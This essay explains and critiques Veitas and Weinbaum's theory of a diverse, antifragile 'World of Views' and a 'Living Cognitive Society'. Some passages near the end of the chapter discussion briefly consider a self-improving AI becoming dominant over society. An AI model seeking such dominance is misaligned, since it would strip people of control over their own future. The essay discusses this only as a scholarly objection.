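# Veitas and Weinbaum's "World of Views" and "Living Cognitive Society"

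## The authors, the two texts and their idea of a singularity

Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum (who also writes as Weaver) are complex systems theorists who worked at the Global Brain Institute, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium. In two linked texts they describe how society might develop as its machines become more intelligent. Futurists often call this prospect the technological singularity and picture it as an event in which machines overtake human intelligence, then improve themselves until nobody can follow or predict them. Veitas and Weinbaum instead picture a long process in which many kinds of human and machine intelligence develop side by side and no single mind or authority takes charge.

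*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes a future society of this kind. *Living Cognitive Society* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2016) applies much of the same thinking to society today. These dates are when they posted the texts online; the first was published as a book chapter in 2015 and the second as a journal paper in 2017. Both works are theoretical. Veitas and Weinbaum ran no experiments for them and use examples only to illustrate the argument.

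### The global brain

The institute is named after an idea that Francis Heylighen, a researcher in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), has worked on since the 1990s. Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017), in *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society*, define the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all people and machines as they interact through the internet. "Distributed" means that the intelligence belongs to the network rather than to any one person or computer. The network acts as a nervous system for society as a whole, which is a superorganism (an organism made of organisms).

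One of Heylighen's early proposals shows how such a network could learn. In the brain, the connection between two neurons strengthens when both fire in close succession. Heylighen and Johan Bollen applied the same rule to web pages, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* explains. When a reader opens two pages within a short interval, the software strengthens the link between them, or creates one if there was none. Links that few readers use eventually disappear from view. The web comes to reflect what its users know and want, although none of them planned it.

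Heylighen's group set up the institute within the university's Centre Leo Apostel with a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation, according to the centre's *Global brain and the future information society*. Veitas was affiliated with the centre from February 2012, according to researchportal.be's *Viktoras Veitas*. Heylighen later supervised his doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019).

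Veitas and Weinbaum adopt the idea of the superorganism with a qualification. In the journal paper, they describe it as having "no single locus of control". This is consistent with Heylighen's view, since no person, organisation or computer was in control of the global brain already according to the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web. The two pictures differ in how far the parts come to agree. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), Heylighen predicted more freedom and diversity, but also a global consensus about values and standards. In *The Global Brain*, presented at a 2015 conference in Vienna, he expected self-organisation to keep increasing coordination and reducing conflict.

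Veitas and Weinbaum spoke at the same conference. The abstract of their talk, *Living Cognitive Society* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2015), describes the global brain as an ecology of competing and cooperating minds "rather than a singular unified entity". A nervous system serves one body, whereas the species in an ecology have no common purpose and some die out. Veitas and Weinbaum think society needs groups to break up as much as it needs them to form.

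### How the texts came to be published

The chapter began with a call from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the sociologist Ted Goertzel, who were planning a book on life before a singularity. Their *Call for Book Chapters* set a deadline of 15 February 2013 for abstracts. They were more interested in the gradual effects of new technology on society and the economy than in what fully mature technology would do. Veitas and Weinbaum's theory of the singularity as a slow process suited that brief well.

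Veitas and Weinbaum posted the chapter as a preprint on arXiv in October 2014. Humanity+ Press published it in 2015 as chapter twelve of *The End of the Beginning: Life, Society and Economy on the Brink of the Singularity*. Heylighen (2015) announced the volume to colleagues on 25 August in *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*. In chapter ten, *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen (2013) argued that superhuman intelligence would arise across the whole network of people and machines, and would gain a practical version of omniscience and omnipotence within a few decades.

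*Living Cognitive Society* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2017) grew out of the Vienna talk, which Veitas and Weinbaum gave in the global brain track of a summit on the information society, held from 3 to 7 June 2015. The summit's announcement (ISIS Summit Vienna 2015) shows that the organisers planned from the start to invite the track's authors to write full papers for a journal's special issue. The paper appeared on pages 16 to 26 of volume 114 of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Heylighen and Lenartowicz, the institute's directors, edited that issue, dated January 2017.

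Both texts appeared under editors who were already committed to the idea of a global brain. Ben Goertzel had founded the Global Brain Group, a circle of researchers, with Heylighen in 1996. The institute also paid for the journal paper, though Veitas and Weinbaum state that it had no influence on the content beyond support and encouragement. Such ties are common in a small field, and the Goertzels promised peer review for every chapter. Still, publication gives little evidence of whether the argument would persuade readers who don't share its starting point.

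### Singularity as a process

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a function becomes infinite and the normal rules stop applying. He suggested that a curve of human development, extended into the near future, would reach such a point, perhaps when people build an artificial intelligence that can build a better one. The statistician I. J. Good had described that mechanism in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

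Veitas and Weinbaum doubt that anyone can think usefully about what would follow a singularity. They suggest that a lizard or an insect might be a thousand times less intelligent than a person, and that people can imagine a mind a thousand times greater than their own no better than such an animal could imagine a human mind. They focus instead on the approach to the singularity, which they call the brink of Singularity, and redefine the singularity as the process of intelligence escaping the constraints of biology.

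In their account, this began about 2.5 million years ago, when humans started to make tools. People who lived through the Scientific Revolution, or who used the library of Alexandria, may also have felt that they were on the brink of great change. The process has a direction, even if nobody can predict its course. It blurs the line between natural and artificial, as bionic limbs, artificial organs and partly autonomous machines already do. Living bodies need not disappear, but technology will shape them more than natural evolution does.

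The authors call the growth of intelligence through technology "intelligence expansion". In a footnote they distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. Expansion covers growth at any pace, gradual or extremely fast, so they don't deny that an explosion could happen, but treat it as one possible episode in a longer history.

Veitas and Weinbaum seem to have moved towards this view as they wrote. An early abstract of *A World of Views* defined the singularity as intelligence reaching "escape velocity" from biology, which implies a threshold, since a rocket either reaches escape velocity or falls back. The finished chapter keeps the idea of escape but drops the threshold. The drawback is that their idea is now harder to prove wrong than a forecast of an explosion, because a process that started 2.5 million years ago and includes every speed of growth is compatible with almost any future.

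In a November 2025 talk, the economist Glen Weyl similarly argued that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025).

### The feedback loop

Veitas and Weinbaum base their explanation of what drives the expansion on models. An agent behaves intelligently when it builds a model of its surroundings and acts on that model. A better model lets it anticipate more accurately what comes next, so natural selection favours organisms with good models. On this view, brains evolved because they can revise a model much faster than genetic change can. Technology continues the trend by helping people model the world as it is, imagine one they would prefer, and bring it about.

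This produces a loop. Better models let people foresee what an intervention will do, which gives them more power to change their surroundings. The changed surroundings then pose problems that the old models don't cover, so people have to build better models.

Veitas and Weinbaum use farming as an example. Early farmers knew only the basics of raising plants and animals, but that was enough for them to settle and secure a steadier supply of food than hunting and gathering offered. Once settled, they had to work out how to store goods, forecast the weather, build shelters and deal with waste. As they solved these problems, they gained knowledge and began to specialise. They used the knowledge to enlarge their settlements, which created further problems, such as how to divide labour and trade with strangers.

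Veitas and Weinbaum add that better nutrition, a more complicated social life and perhaps more free time made people smarter. This is the weakest part of the example, because they cite no evidence for it and the skeletons of many early farmers show worse health than those of earlier foragers. But the loop doesn't depend on this claim, only on settlements continuing to produce problems and people continuing to solve enough of them.

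Measurement is a harder problem. Veitas and Weinbaum call the attempt to quantify intelligence "highly misleading", and they give no other test of whether it has expanded over a given period, or how fast. The farming story shows knowledge, tools and settlements growing together, but it leaves open whether people became more intelligent or simply inherited more from those before them. That distinction matters less if one counts the whole society as the thing that thinks, as they are inclined to do.

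The loop also doesn't guarantee that models keep up with the world. Veitas and Weinbaum believe the models are now falling behind because people change their surroundings faster than they can understand them. In their view, people then act on these unreliable models and make the situation less stable. They respond to this danger by arguing for a World of Views, a society in which many worldviews interact and none is in command.

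### Agents and worldviews

In both texts, an agent is anything to which one can ascribe some degree of autonomy, intention and identity. The authors draw here on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who treated technologies as participants in social life. People, self-driving cars, companies and cities are all agents. An agent need not correspond to one body. In the journal paper, Veitas and Weinbaum credit Agatha Christie with two social identities, because she also wrote romances as Mary Westmacott, and count Nicolas Bourbaki as a single identity, although a group of mathematicians published under that name.

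The definition has no lower limit and leaves unclear who does the ascribing. It lets Veitas and Weinbaum use one vocabulary for people, machines and mixtures of the two, so they needn't describe the future as a contest between "us" and "them". In the early abstract of *A World of Views* they go further and argue that giving up this story would make conflict between humans and machines less likely, since agents act on their models of one another. That is plausible where mistrust causes the conflict, but a change of story would not remove a clash between a machine's goals and people's interests.

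A worldview is the whole way in which an agent or group makes sense of itself, others and the world, including its values and habits of action. Every worldview is selective: it settles which things count as real and which deserve admiration or contempt. Veitas and Weinbaum distinguish three planes within it:

- The objective plane consists of given facts and their organisation, such as the cycle of the seasons. The sciences do most to shape it.
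- The subjective plane consists of an individual's experiences and the beliefs they lead to, for example that a certain person is trustworthy.
- The intersubjective plane consists of what people settle among themselves, such as the principle that all men are born equal.

Veitas and Weinbaum think that a worldview gets its complexity from the interplay of all three planes, though people often stress one and play down the others. Organisations have worldviews too. A company expresses its worldview in by-laws, a city in regulations and a state in laws. An agent's worldview affects what it notices, which in turn changes its worldview.

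The concept of a worldview fits the feedback loop only loosely. In the loop, intelligence grows as models improve. A worldview also contains values, and a community can change its values without getting better at prediction. Yet *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2015) describes an agent's intelligence expansion as "synonymous with the evolution of the worldview" that characterises the agent. By that definition, a religious conversion might count as growth in intelligence. Readers who think of intelligence as skill at solving problems will find this odd, and Veitas and Weinbaum's later work moves further from that ordinary sense.

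### Interactions and the traits of single agents

In the chapter, Veitas and Weinbaum write that the specific characteristics of future agents "do not matter". They mean that society takes its shape mostly from interactions among agents, and much less from what any particular agent is like. Part of the reason is that in complex systems, large patterns arise from many small exchanges and small causes can have large effects.

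The journal paper argues more specifically from information overload. As the amount of information grows, each participant can process a smaller share of it. Knowledge prepared in advance becomes less useful, and participants rely more on what they can get from others when they need it. Veitas and Weinbaum give the example of a traveller who once memorised a route and now consults a map on a phone, changing course when a meeting moves or a flight is late. Getting about now depends less on the traveller's memory and more on the exchange with the map. They conclude that how participants communicate increasingly matters more than the properties of any one of them.

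This is a reasonable account of a society whose members have broadly similar limits. Veitas and Weinbaum assume that condition when they describe a society in which no worldview is dominant, but they don't show that it will last. An agent that could process far more information than everyone else would depend less on others, and they would come to depend more on it. Even the map example can illustrate this unequal dependence, since millions of travellers may consult a map that one company controls.

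Some of the chapter's own material points in the same direction. Veitas and Weinbaum explain that height varies within narrow bounds, so a sample of a thousand people gives a good idea of the whole population. But wealth and influence follow a power law, without such bounds, so in theory one person could own more than everybody else combined. If capability in a society of humans and machines were distributed like wealth, the traits of the most capable agent could matter more than those of all the rest. They also observe that a few large companies control most of the information on the internet. They think such hubs should be dissolved, but that goal is not a reason to expect that none will prevail.

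The feedback loop doesn't exclude this outcome either. Veitas and Weinbaum state that it operates at every scale, beginning with single agents. Good's self-improving machine runs the same loop inside one agent. It models its own design, changes the design, and uses the improved version to model it again. If the loop ran much faster in that agent than in the rest of society, its goals would matter a great deal. Veitas and Weinbaum could answer that any such agent is a network of interacting parts, as every agent is in the journal paper. That may well be right, but it wouldn't protect the agents outside that network.

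## "A World of Views" (2015): the argument from fragility to abundance

Veitas and Weinbaum give two arguments for their World of Views. The first is that society needs many interacting worldviews to withstand the instability that its own technology creates. The second is that people will create many worldviews anyway once technology frees them from scarcity. Here they draw on Nietzsche's distinction between reactive forces, which respond to a threat or a lack, and active forces, which create something new when nothing compels them to.

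### What makes society fragile

The risk theorist Nassim Taleb calls a thing fragile if volatility, error and disorder harm it. A china cup is safest when people leave it alone. Nobody can leave a society alone, because its members constantly react to one another. Veitas and Weinbaum therefore look less for its weak points than for the processes that turn small shocks into large ones. They describe three:

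- Hyper-connectivity links every agent to many others, so a local disturbance can spread across the world before anyone notices it. An outbreak of disease becomes a pandemic, or a rumour brings down a financial market.
- Reflexivity means that agents' beliefs about a system change the system itself. When a share price dips by chance, nervous traders may expect a further fall and sell. Their sales push the price down, which leads others to sell too.
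- Accelerating change occurs because agents react to information with actions that create more information. People can process only so much of it, and once events outpace them they no longer see trouble coming.

Veitas and Weinbaum think the usual response to a shock, restricting a society's members, makes things worse. Keeping an injured limb still helps at first, but the stiffness can outlast the injury and leave the limb weaker than before. Similarly, a society that meets every shock with restrictions loses the range of responses it will need for the next one. The analogy has limits, since some restrictions, such as quarantine, do stop a shock from spreading.

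### The clockwork worldview

Technology amplifies what people do, including their mistakes. But living things amplify too, since a successful species makes many copies of itself from scarce resources, yet life has lasted for billions of years. Veitas and Weinbaum conclude that the problem is how people design and run their technology. Many people still hold what they call the Newtonian worldview, a picture of the universe as clockwork that science can fully understand and control. These people build supply chains, armies and computer chips as efficient machines whose parts depend closely on one another. One faulty bit on a chip may cause a large computer to malfunction, whereas a person loses thousands of neurons a day with little effect.

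That contrast is a little unfair to engineers, who have long built error-correcting memory and backup systems. It works better as a criticism of governments and other institutions that rely on forecasts. Veitas and Weinbaum give three reasons why such models increasingly fail.

One reason is that complex systems are hard to simplify. In a stable system, a modeller can keep the few variables that matter and drop the rest. When most variables affect one another in feedback loops, the modeller must choose between a complicated model that explains little and a simple one that is unrealistic. Policymakers usually prefer the simple one, which gives them a false sense of control. Another reason is that rapid change makes the past a poor guide to the future.

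The last reason is statistical. Wealth isn't confined to a narrow range as height is, so no sample, however large, reveals how rich the richest person is. The reach of a news story is equally hard to estimate from a sample. Veitas and Weinbaum go too far when they say statistical models "simply fail" in such cases, because statisticians can estimate roughly how often extreme values occur. But these estimates are least reliable for the rare events that do the most damage.

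"A World of Views" describes three possible futures. Society may collapse in a cascade of disasters, or somebody may bring progress under control by force, probably with violence and the loss of many of its benefits. In the third future, society flourishes and intelligence keeps expanding. Veitas and Weinbaum think society can reach this future only by becoming antifragile, Taleb's word for something that gains from shocks and disorder instead of merely surviving them.

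### Evolution as an investor

An ideal society would amplify its lucky accidents and suppress its harmful ones. Veitas and Weinbaum argue that evolution comes close to doing this without foresight, even though the task seems to require perfect foresight. Mutation produces variants and the environment removes most of them. The survivors multiply and become the starting point for new variants. Nearly all living things still use DNA-copying machinery that evolved billions of years ago, although most species that ever lived are extinct. Evolution needs only a few successes, because a failed species does almost no harm to the living world and a successful one may have countless descendants.

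In mathematical terms, the payoff is convex. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, compare an even treatment with an uneven one that has the same average. If f(x) is the benefit from a dose x, and the uneven treatment alternates between a dose higher by λ and a dose lower by λ, the gain from unevenness is

[f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x).

A positive result means variation helps. If the benefit were the square of the dose, for instance, two doses of 10 would give an average benefit of 100, while doses of 8 and 12 would give 104. Taleb and West cite research on medical ventilators as a real example. Constant high pressure harms patients, but occasional spikes can reopen collapsed parts of the lung.

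Taleb and West also stress that a system is antifragile only with respect to a particular variable and over a certain range of variation. Veitas and Weinbaum speak of an antifragile society in general, without saying which shocks it would gain from, how large they could be, or how to measure the gain. Researchers are only starting to develop such measures even for much simpler systems. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) presents a test that checks groups of AI agents for a pattern of responses compatible with future antifragility, but it does not claim that the agents already improve under stress.

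Veitas and Weinbaum qualify their argument in a footnote, saying that trial and error works best where surroundings change often and unpredictably, while prediction works better where they are stable. A computer model in *Pathways to cultural adaptation* gives a similar result. When the usefulness of skills changed often, its simulated populations stayed loosely connected and learned many skills instead of mastering a few.

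### Containing failures and spreading successes

In a World of Views, worldviews play the part that species play in evolution. In their early abstract, Veitas and Weinbaum state the guiding principle that failures should stay local and successes should spread. They rely on three properties to achieve this.

Diversity means that society always has several ways to reach a goal. People invest any surplus in creating more options, even though most will fail. Veitas and Weinbaum expect many parallel space projects, for example, to bring space travel closer than a single state programme would. Modularity means that a worldview consists of fairly independent bundles of ideas, values and practices, so a community can replace one bundle and keep the rest. Openness is a readiness to change and to learn from rivals, though an open community still rejects what doesn't fit. Without openness, a community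 can at best survive shocks without gaining from them.

Suppose a religious community tries a new way of running schools. If the experiment fails, it mainly harms that community's own pupils, but if it succeeds, other communities can copy the schools without adopting the religion. Veitas and Weinbaum expect this pattern even in a highly connected world, because people who share a worldview communicate more with one another than with outsiders. They compare the resulting boundaries to cell membranes.

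Research on group problem-solving supports the idea that partial separation helps. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, laboratory experiments and computer models show that partly connected groups keep a wider range of solutions, which they can later combine. Groups with too many connections all settle on the same answer, while those with too few don't combine their solutions. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* adds that fully connected networks do well on simple tasks, but partly connected ones do much better on complex tasks. However, restricting the flow of information can leave some parts of a network worse off than others.

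It is less clear that the membranes will survive. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* traces how go players have opened their games. After the Second World War, openings were most varied when players belonged to many small communities. They became less varied in the internet era and the era of superhuman AI, as players formed fewer and larger groups. Go players all want to win, so they have more reason to converge than people with different values do. Even so, this decline in variety is the opposite of what Veitas and Weinbaum expect connection to produce.

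Copying what works is also dangerous because some practices seem successful for years before they fail, and by then everyone may have adopted them. Banks became more dependent on one another in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and the calm of that period made the arrangement seem safe.

### The risk of ruin

The investment strategy depends on no single failure being fatal. In an invented example, each trial costs 1 unit and one trial in 100 returns 500, so 100 trials bring a net gain of 400 units on average. Now suppose each trial also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying everything. The chance of surviving n trials is 0.999 to the power of n, which is about 90% for 100 trials and 37% for 1,000. A society that survived 1,000 trials could expect to be 4,000 units richer, but it probably wouldn't survive them. A society that runs more trials therefore has to make each one safer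 to keep the same chance of survival. To keep that chance at 90% over 1,000 trials, it would have to reduce the risk of destruction in each trial to 1 in 10,000.

Barriers can change this result. If ten separate communities run 100 trials each, and a disaster destroys only the community that caused it, the chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 16 billion. So the argument for a World of Views is strong when failures stay local but weak when they can reach everyone.

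Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, posted in the same month as Veitas and Weinbaum's chapter. They accept trial and error where harm is local and recoverable, but argue that people should not take risks that could cause global and irreversible harm, because anyone who keeps repeating even a tiny risk of ruin is eventually ruined. They say that nature's experiments mostly stay local because oceans, mountains and climates stop failures from spreading, whereas trade and travel now carry them around the world. Their application of this principle to genetically modified crops is controversial, but the argument about repeated risk doesn't depend on it. Taleb and West later made survival part of the definition of overall antifragility by requiring that a system both gain from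 variation and have a limit on its worst losses.

Veitas and Weinbaum treat that limit as a fact about evolution and don't explain how society would secure it. Yet they write that a person of fairly modest means can already build a nuclear device, a lethal biological agent or a highly damaging computer virus. This exaggerates how easily anyone could obtain nuclear material, but the biological case alone is a problem for their argument. Their membranes consist of differences in belief and habits of communication, which may slow the spread of an idea but would do little to stop an infection.

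*A World of Views* does recommend "calculated" risks, and it ends by urging people to try very hard to avoid fatal errors. This means identifying dangerous experiments in advance, which is hard to reconcile with Veitas and Weinbaum's distrust of prediction. But Taleb and colleagues argue that one can often tell whether harm could spread by examining how a system is connected, without predicting what the harm will be. *A World of Views* could therefore leave most experiments free and restrict the few that might have global effects. *Position* (2025), which urges AI safety researchers to adopt antifragility, takes this approach. It recommends using volatility only within safety constraints and keeping conventional safeguards as a safety net.

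### Whose survival?

The comparison with evolution raises another difficulty. Life gains from shocks because species die and make room for others, but humanity is a single species. Veitas and Weinbaum explain that each level of the living world is antifragile because the parts below it are fragile. An antifragile society would therefore need some of its parts to fail regularly.

The text allows two replies. First, the parts that fail could be worldviews and institutions, and the people in them would be free to move elsewhere. Many modern failures work like this. When a company closes, for example, its staff find other jobs. Second, if humans and machines eventually diversify into many kinds of mind, intelligence would no longer depend on one species. But this safeguard would arrive only after the dangerous period it is supposed to help society survive.

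Veitas and Weinbaum concede that a World of Views doesn't promise "a peaceful and safe world for every individual". They claim only that it safeguards the expansion of intelligence and the wealth that comes with it. A reader who cares mainly about the people alive during the transition has reason to want more, since intelligence might continue to expand even if things went very badly for those people.

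### Abundance and choice zones

In the argument from plenty, Veitas and Weinbaum start by expecting technology to make food, energy, knowledge, health care and physical safety almost unlimited, so that everyone would live at least as well as the richest do today. They take this idea largely from two optimistic books, one by Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler and the other by Eric Drexler, and acknowledge that nothing guarantees it.

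Their own contribution concerns how abundance would affect evolution. Any evolutionary process needs a source of variation, a way of selecting among variants and a way of preserving the ones selected. Selection gives the process its direction. Today much of this selection comes from physical constraints. A shortage of clean energy, for instance, pushes people to invent new sources. When technology removes a constraint, it opens what Veitas and Weinbaum call a choice zone, a range of options that are all equally good for survival. The choice of cheeses in a supermarket is a small example.

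Choices in such a zone have no evolutionary use at first. But other people notice them and respond, so the choices begin to affect status, preferences and values, and in time become selection pressures themselves. Clothing, for example, once served mainly to protect the body. After people had solved that problem, they used clothes to express character, occupation and social standing, and these purposes came to determine how clothing developed. Veitas and Weinbaum expect taste and philosophical commitment to replace survival in the same way across most of life.

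The changes would eventually reach bodies and brains. People might edit their memories, alter their personalities or merge their minds with others. Those who value reason above everything could make themselves resemble the Vulcans of *Star Trek*. Veitas and Weinbaum foresee many "mind species" that perceive reality in very different ways, and compare their emergence to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago.

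For support they cite a 2013 paper by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who found that a population's capacity to produce new variants can grow without any pressure to adapt. This makes it more plausible that variety would continue under abundance, but it doesn't show whether the new values would be good or would keep society safe.

### Bootstrapping

Veitas and Weinbaum join their two arguments into a loop. Diversity makes society antifragile, which lets it survive long enough to become abundant. Abundance then gives people the means and freedom to diversify further. They call this process bootstrapping, because each part helps produce the others. It requires only enough wealth for aggressive competition to stop making economic or political sense, together with a psychological change in which people give up habits of fear and aggression.

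Such a loop can also run backwards, because positive feedback amplifies any disturbance, as Veitas and Weinbaum say of financial markets. A severe shock could destroy the surplus that funds experiments, leaving society with fewer options and more exposed to the next shock. Veitas and Weinbaum don't estimate how much diversity or wealth society needs before the loop reliably runs in the right direction.

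The two arguments are also in tension. In the argument from danger, experiments make society stronger because harsh conditions remove the ones that don't work. In the argument from plenty, those conditions disappear and people select what they admire, so a practice might spread because it is beautiful or prestigious while making society more fragile. Veitas and Weinbaum note that variants can compete even in an undemanding environment, so selection would continue, but it might no longer favor resilience.

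### Would abundance end rivalry?

Veitas and Weinbaum quote John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that humanity could solve its economic problem within a century and then struggle to find a purpose. They leave out a passage in which Keynes separates absolute needs, such as food, from needs that come from the desire to be superior to others. He thought the latter "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general level of wealth. Skidelsky, in *How Much Is Enough*, goes further and argues that richer societies are likely to become more acquisitive as these relative wants grow stronger.

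Fashion illustrates the problem. Technology made clothes plentiful, and people went on to compete over how their clothes made them look to others. Veitas and Weinbaum could reply that rivalry over style is much less dangerous than rivalry over food, and they never promise that all conflict will end. They also hope that intelligence will give people the means to overcome a selfish and brutal nature. But power is scarce by definition, since a group loses its independence when another rules it. Computing capacity may remain scarce too if growing numbers of minds want more of it.

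Keynes also assumed that population would not increase much. The economist Robin Hanson, another contributor to the book, has explored what happens if it does. According to the Foresight Institute's (2023) summary of one of his talks, he expects affordable brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains, to bring about an economy focused on subsistence. If anyone can copy a worker cheaply, competition may push wages down towards the cost of running the copy. Total output could be enormous while each mind earned barely enough to continue. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, but a society might choose to limit copying or share the proceeds. Either policy would require rules that bind everyone, including communities whose worldview favours making as many copies as possible.

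### Is it the only workable arrangement?

Veitas and Weinbaum conclude that a World of Views is "likely to be the only feasible configuration" for sustaining the expansion of intelligence. Elsewhere they call their case an "informed speculation", which describes it better. They argue mainly by elimination: collapse is undesirable and central control depends on models that no longer work, so only an antifragile society remains.

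The argument leaves out mixed arrangements. For example, a society could allow free experiment in most areas but keep strict common controls on engineered diseases. It could also build diversity and modularity into its power grids, banks and food supplies while people still lived in nation states with broadly shared values. Either arrangement might provide much of the benefit that Veitas and Weinbaum describe.

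Another possibility is that a single machine becomes dominant. *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a commentary in the same book on a chapter about the global brain, objects that individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before a flourishing global brain could emerge. The objection applies equally to a World of Views, which also needs time to develop. A dominant AI might not depend on the slow, error-prone models that Veitas and Weinbaum have in mind when they dismiss central control. It still could not predict a complex world perfectly, but it would only have to stay ahead of its rivals.

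Veitas and Weinbaum also expect society to converge on an antifragile form if it doesn't collapse first, because no other form could cope with accelerating change. Even if they are right that survival requires antifragility, that gives little reason to expect society to achieve it, since most species that needed to adapt to a changing environment died out.

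## "Living Cognitive Society" (2017) and the simulation that followed

In the journal paper, Veitas and Weinbaum ask what kind of society could thrive while change keeps accelerating. They consider the same pressures that they blamed for fragility in the chapter, but now write about today's society and its near future. They also stop relying on abundance, which makes their claims easier to compare with the world but removes one of the chapter's two arguments for a World of Views.

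Veitas and Weinbaum start from change and picture a "viscous" society, a flow that thickens in places into states, companies and families, which are stable for a while but eventually dissolve. They think most accounts of society do the reverse, starting from stable and often hierarchical structures and treating change as a passage from one stable state to another. Whether an institution looks stable depends on how long one watches it, just as a photograph with a short exposure freezes the cars in a street and one with a very long exposure makes them vanish.

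The comparison is good, but it also shows why the choice of exposure matters. A historian would call a constitution that lasts a hundred years temporary, though nearly everyone who lives under it would experience it as permanent. In a version of the paper quoted in P2P Foundation's *Society as a Living Cognitive System*, Veitas and Weinbaum reject both disorder and fixed order and call for "a fine balance of ever adapting temporary structures".

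### Parts within parts

This society has the structure of the World of Views. Each person, company or city that embodies a worldview is both a whole and a part of something larger. A company, for example, is a population of employees and also a member of a market. Veitas and Weinbaum think this lets them describe interactions between entities at different scales, such as a person and a state, in the same terms as interactions between two people.

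Two opposed processes continually change the structure. In integration, some agents begin to coordinate more closely with one another than with everyone else, until they form a recognisable unit. In disintegration, that coordination weakens until nothing separates insiders from outsiders. Both processes are always at work, though one is always stronger. Veitas and Weinbaum adapt this pair from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari and from Manuel DeLanda, who explained social units as assemblages of parts that keep some independence. Habits hold an assemblage together, and breaking them loosens it. The same member can do both. For example, a manager can enforce a company's routines while planning to leave with half the staff.

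There is a limit to how fluid such a society can be. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) state that agents at a lower scale must usually be more stable than the units they compose, because unstable parts make larger organisation much less probable. In his thesis, Veitas refers on this point to Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers. One builds watches from finished sub-assemblies and loses little work when a customer interrupts, while the other has to start the whole watch again. If teams and companies dissolved too quickly, large coalitions would have to keep starting again, like the second watchmaker. A fluid global society therefore seems to need fairly stable small groups, but the journal paper gives this condition little attention.

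### Individuation and metastability

The philosophical basis for this work comes from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. Simondon began with individuation, the process by which a distinct thing comes to exist out of something less determined. The thing and its surroundings take shape together, and the thing never uses up all its potential for further change. Philosophers since Aristotle have mostly taken individual things as given and explained new ones in terms of older ones, as astronomers explain a planet by starting from a star and a law of planet formation.

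Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, give the example of two people arguing. While they keep talking, one may come to see the other's point, or the quarrel may grow until they stop speaking. Anything they agree on becomes part of a shared structure that both will support later. Their remaining differences could still extend that structure or wreck it.

A system in this condition is metastable, meaning it stays where it is for now but a disturbance can move it. The standard example is water cooled below 0 °C, which can stay liquid if left undisturbed but may freeze if it is exposed to a vibration. Physicists often picture such a system as a ball in a shallow hollow that a push can send over a ridge into a deeper one nearby.

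The hills and hollows in this picture are fixed, but Veitas and Weinbaum add that in a society the landscape changes as the system moves through it. A new political party, for example, takes a free position among the voters and also changes what the other parties stand for, and so which positions are free. They regard this as the main difference between individuation and ordinary self-organisation, in which a system settles into one of several states that the landscape already contains.

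The difference is real, though it may be smaller than Veitas and Weinbaum suggest. In his thesis, Veitas cites a 2008 proposal by Marsh and Onof for a search program in which simulated particles reshape the landscape as they cross it. Researchers can therefore study changing landscapes with ordinary computer models, without adopting Simondon's philosophy.

### Progressive determination

The mechanism of individuation is what the authors call progressive determination. A structure (S) is an arrangement of parts, and an operation (O) is a way of acting on it. Each keeps changing the other:

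S₁ → O₁ → S₂ → O₂ → S₃ → …

In the preprint, Veitas and Weinbaum give a single formula for both kinds of step, apparently by mistake. In the thesis, Veitas corrects the first kind but has the old structure, S₁, produce the new operation. The order of the chain implies this reading:

S₂ = O₁(S₁), O₂ = S₂(O₁).

The first operation turns the first structure into a second, and the second structure then turns the first operation into a new one.

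In an invented example, three friends share some code (S₁), and each changes it at will (O₁). The program improves and strangers join, until the project has sixty members who mostly don't know one another (S₂). Free editing now breaks the program every week, so the members agree that someone must review each change (O₂). Reviewing takes experience, and the project soon divides into a core of reviewers and a larger group of contributors (S₃). Nobody planned this hierarchy. If the contributors come to resent it, some may copy the code and start a rival project, which would be disintegration.

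The two equations are a shorthand for what changes what, and nobody could run them as a model of a society. Taken literally, they would let anyone who knew S₁ and O₁ calculate all later steps, but Veitas and Weinbaum mean nearly the opposite. They note that every step depends on the whole history before it, and *Open Ended Intelligence* holds that nothing settles the outcome until the parties interact.

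Weinbaum and Veitas also compare the process to a computer program that rewrites its own code. This comparison makes the claim of unpredictability more modest and more convincing, because such a program may follow strict rules, yet often the only way to find out what it will do is to run it.

### Development, intelligence and the word "cognitive"

Veitas and Weinbaum believe this kind of social change resembles the way a mind matures. Jean Piaget divided a child's mental growth into stages, and Robert Kegan extended the idea to adults. Kegan held that at each new stage people can examine something that was previously part of how they saw the world. Synthetic cognitive development applies this pattern to any cognitive system, including societies and machines.

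The driving force in the 2014 account is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A system develops along a fairly predictable path when dissonance is low, but several paths are open when it is high. A period of confusion may therefore lead to a more complex way of making sense of things. Weinbaum and Veitas doubt that the sequence of stages has a natural end. They suggest that children pass through similar stages partly because parents and peers exert similar pressures, and that adults may stop developing because those pressures ease.

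Festinger's theory has experimental support, but the experiments concern people, who feel discomfort and try to relieve it. Weinbaum and Veitas propose that emotions steer a person's development when dissonance is high, and that "value systems" would do the same for other agents, but they leave the details to later research. A society can contain conflicting beliefs without maturing as a person does, because its members may simply live with the conflict, or one side may silence the other.

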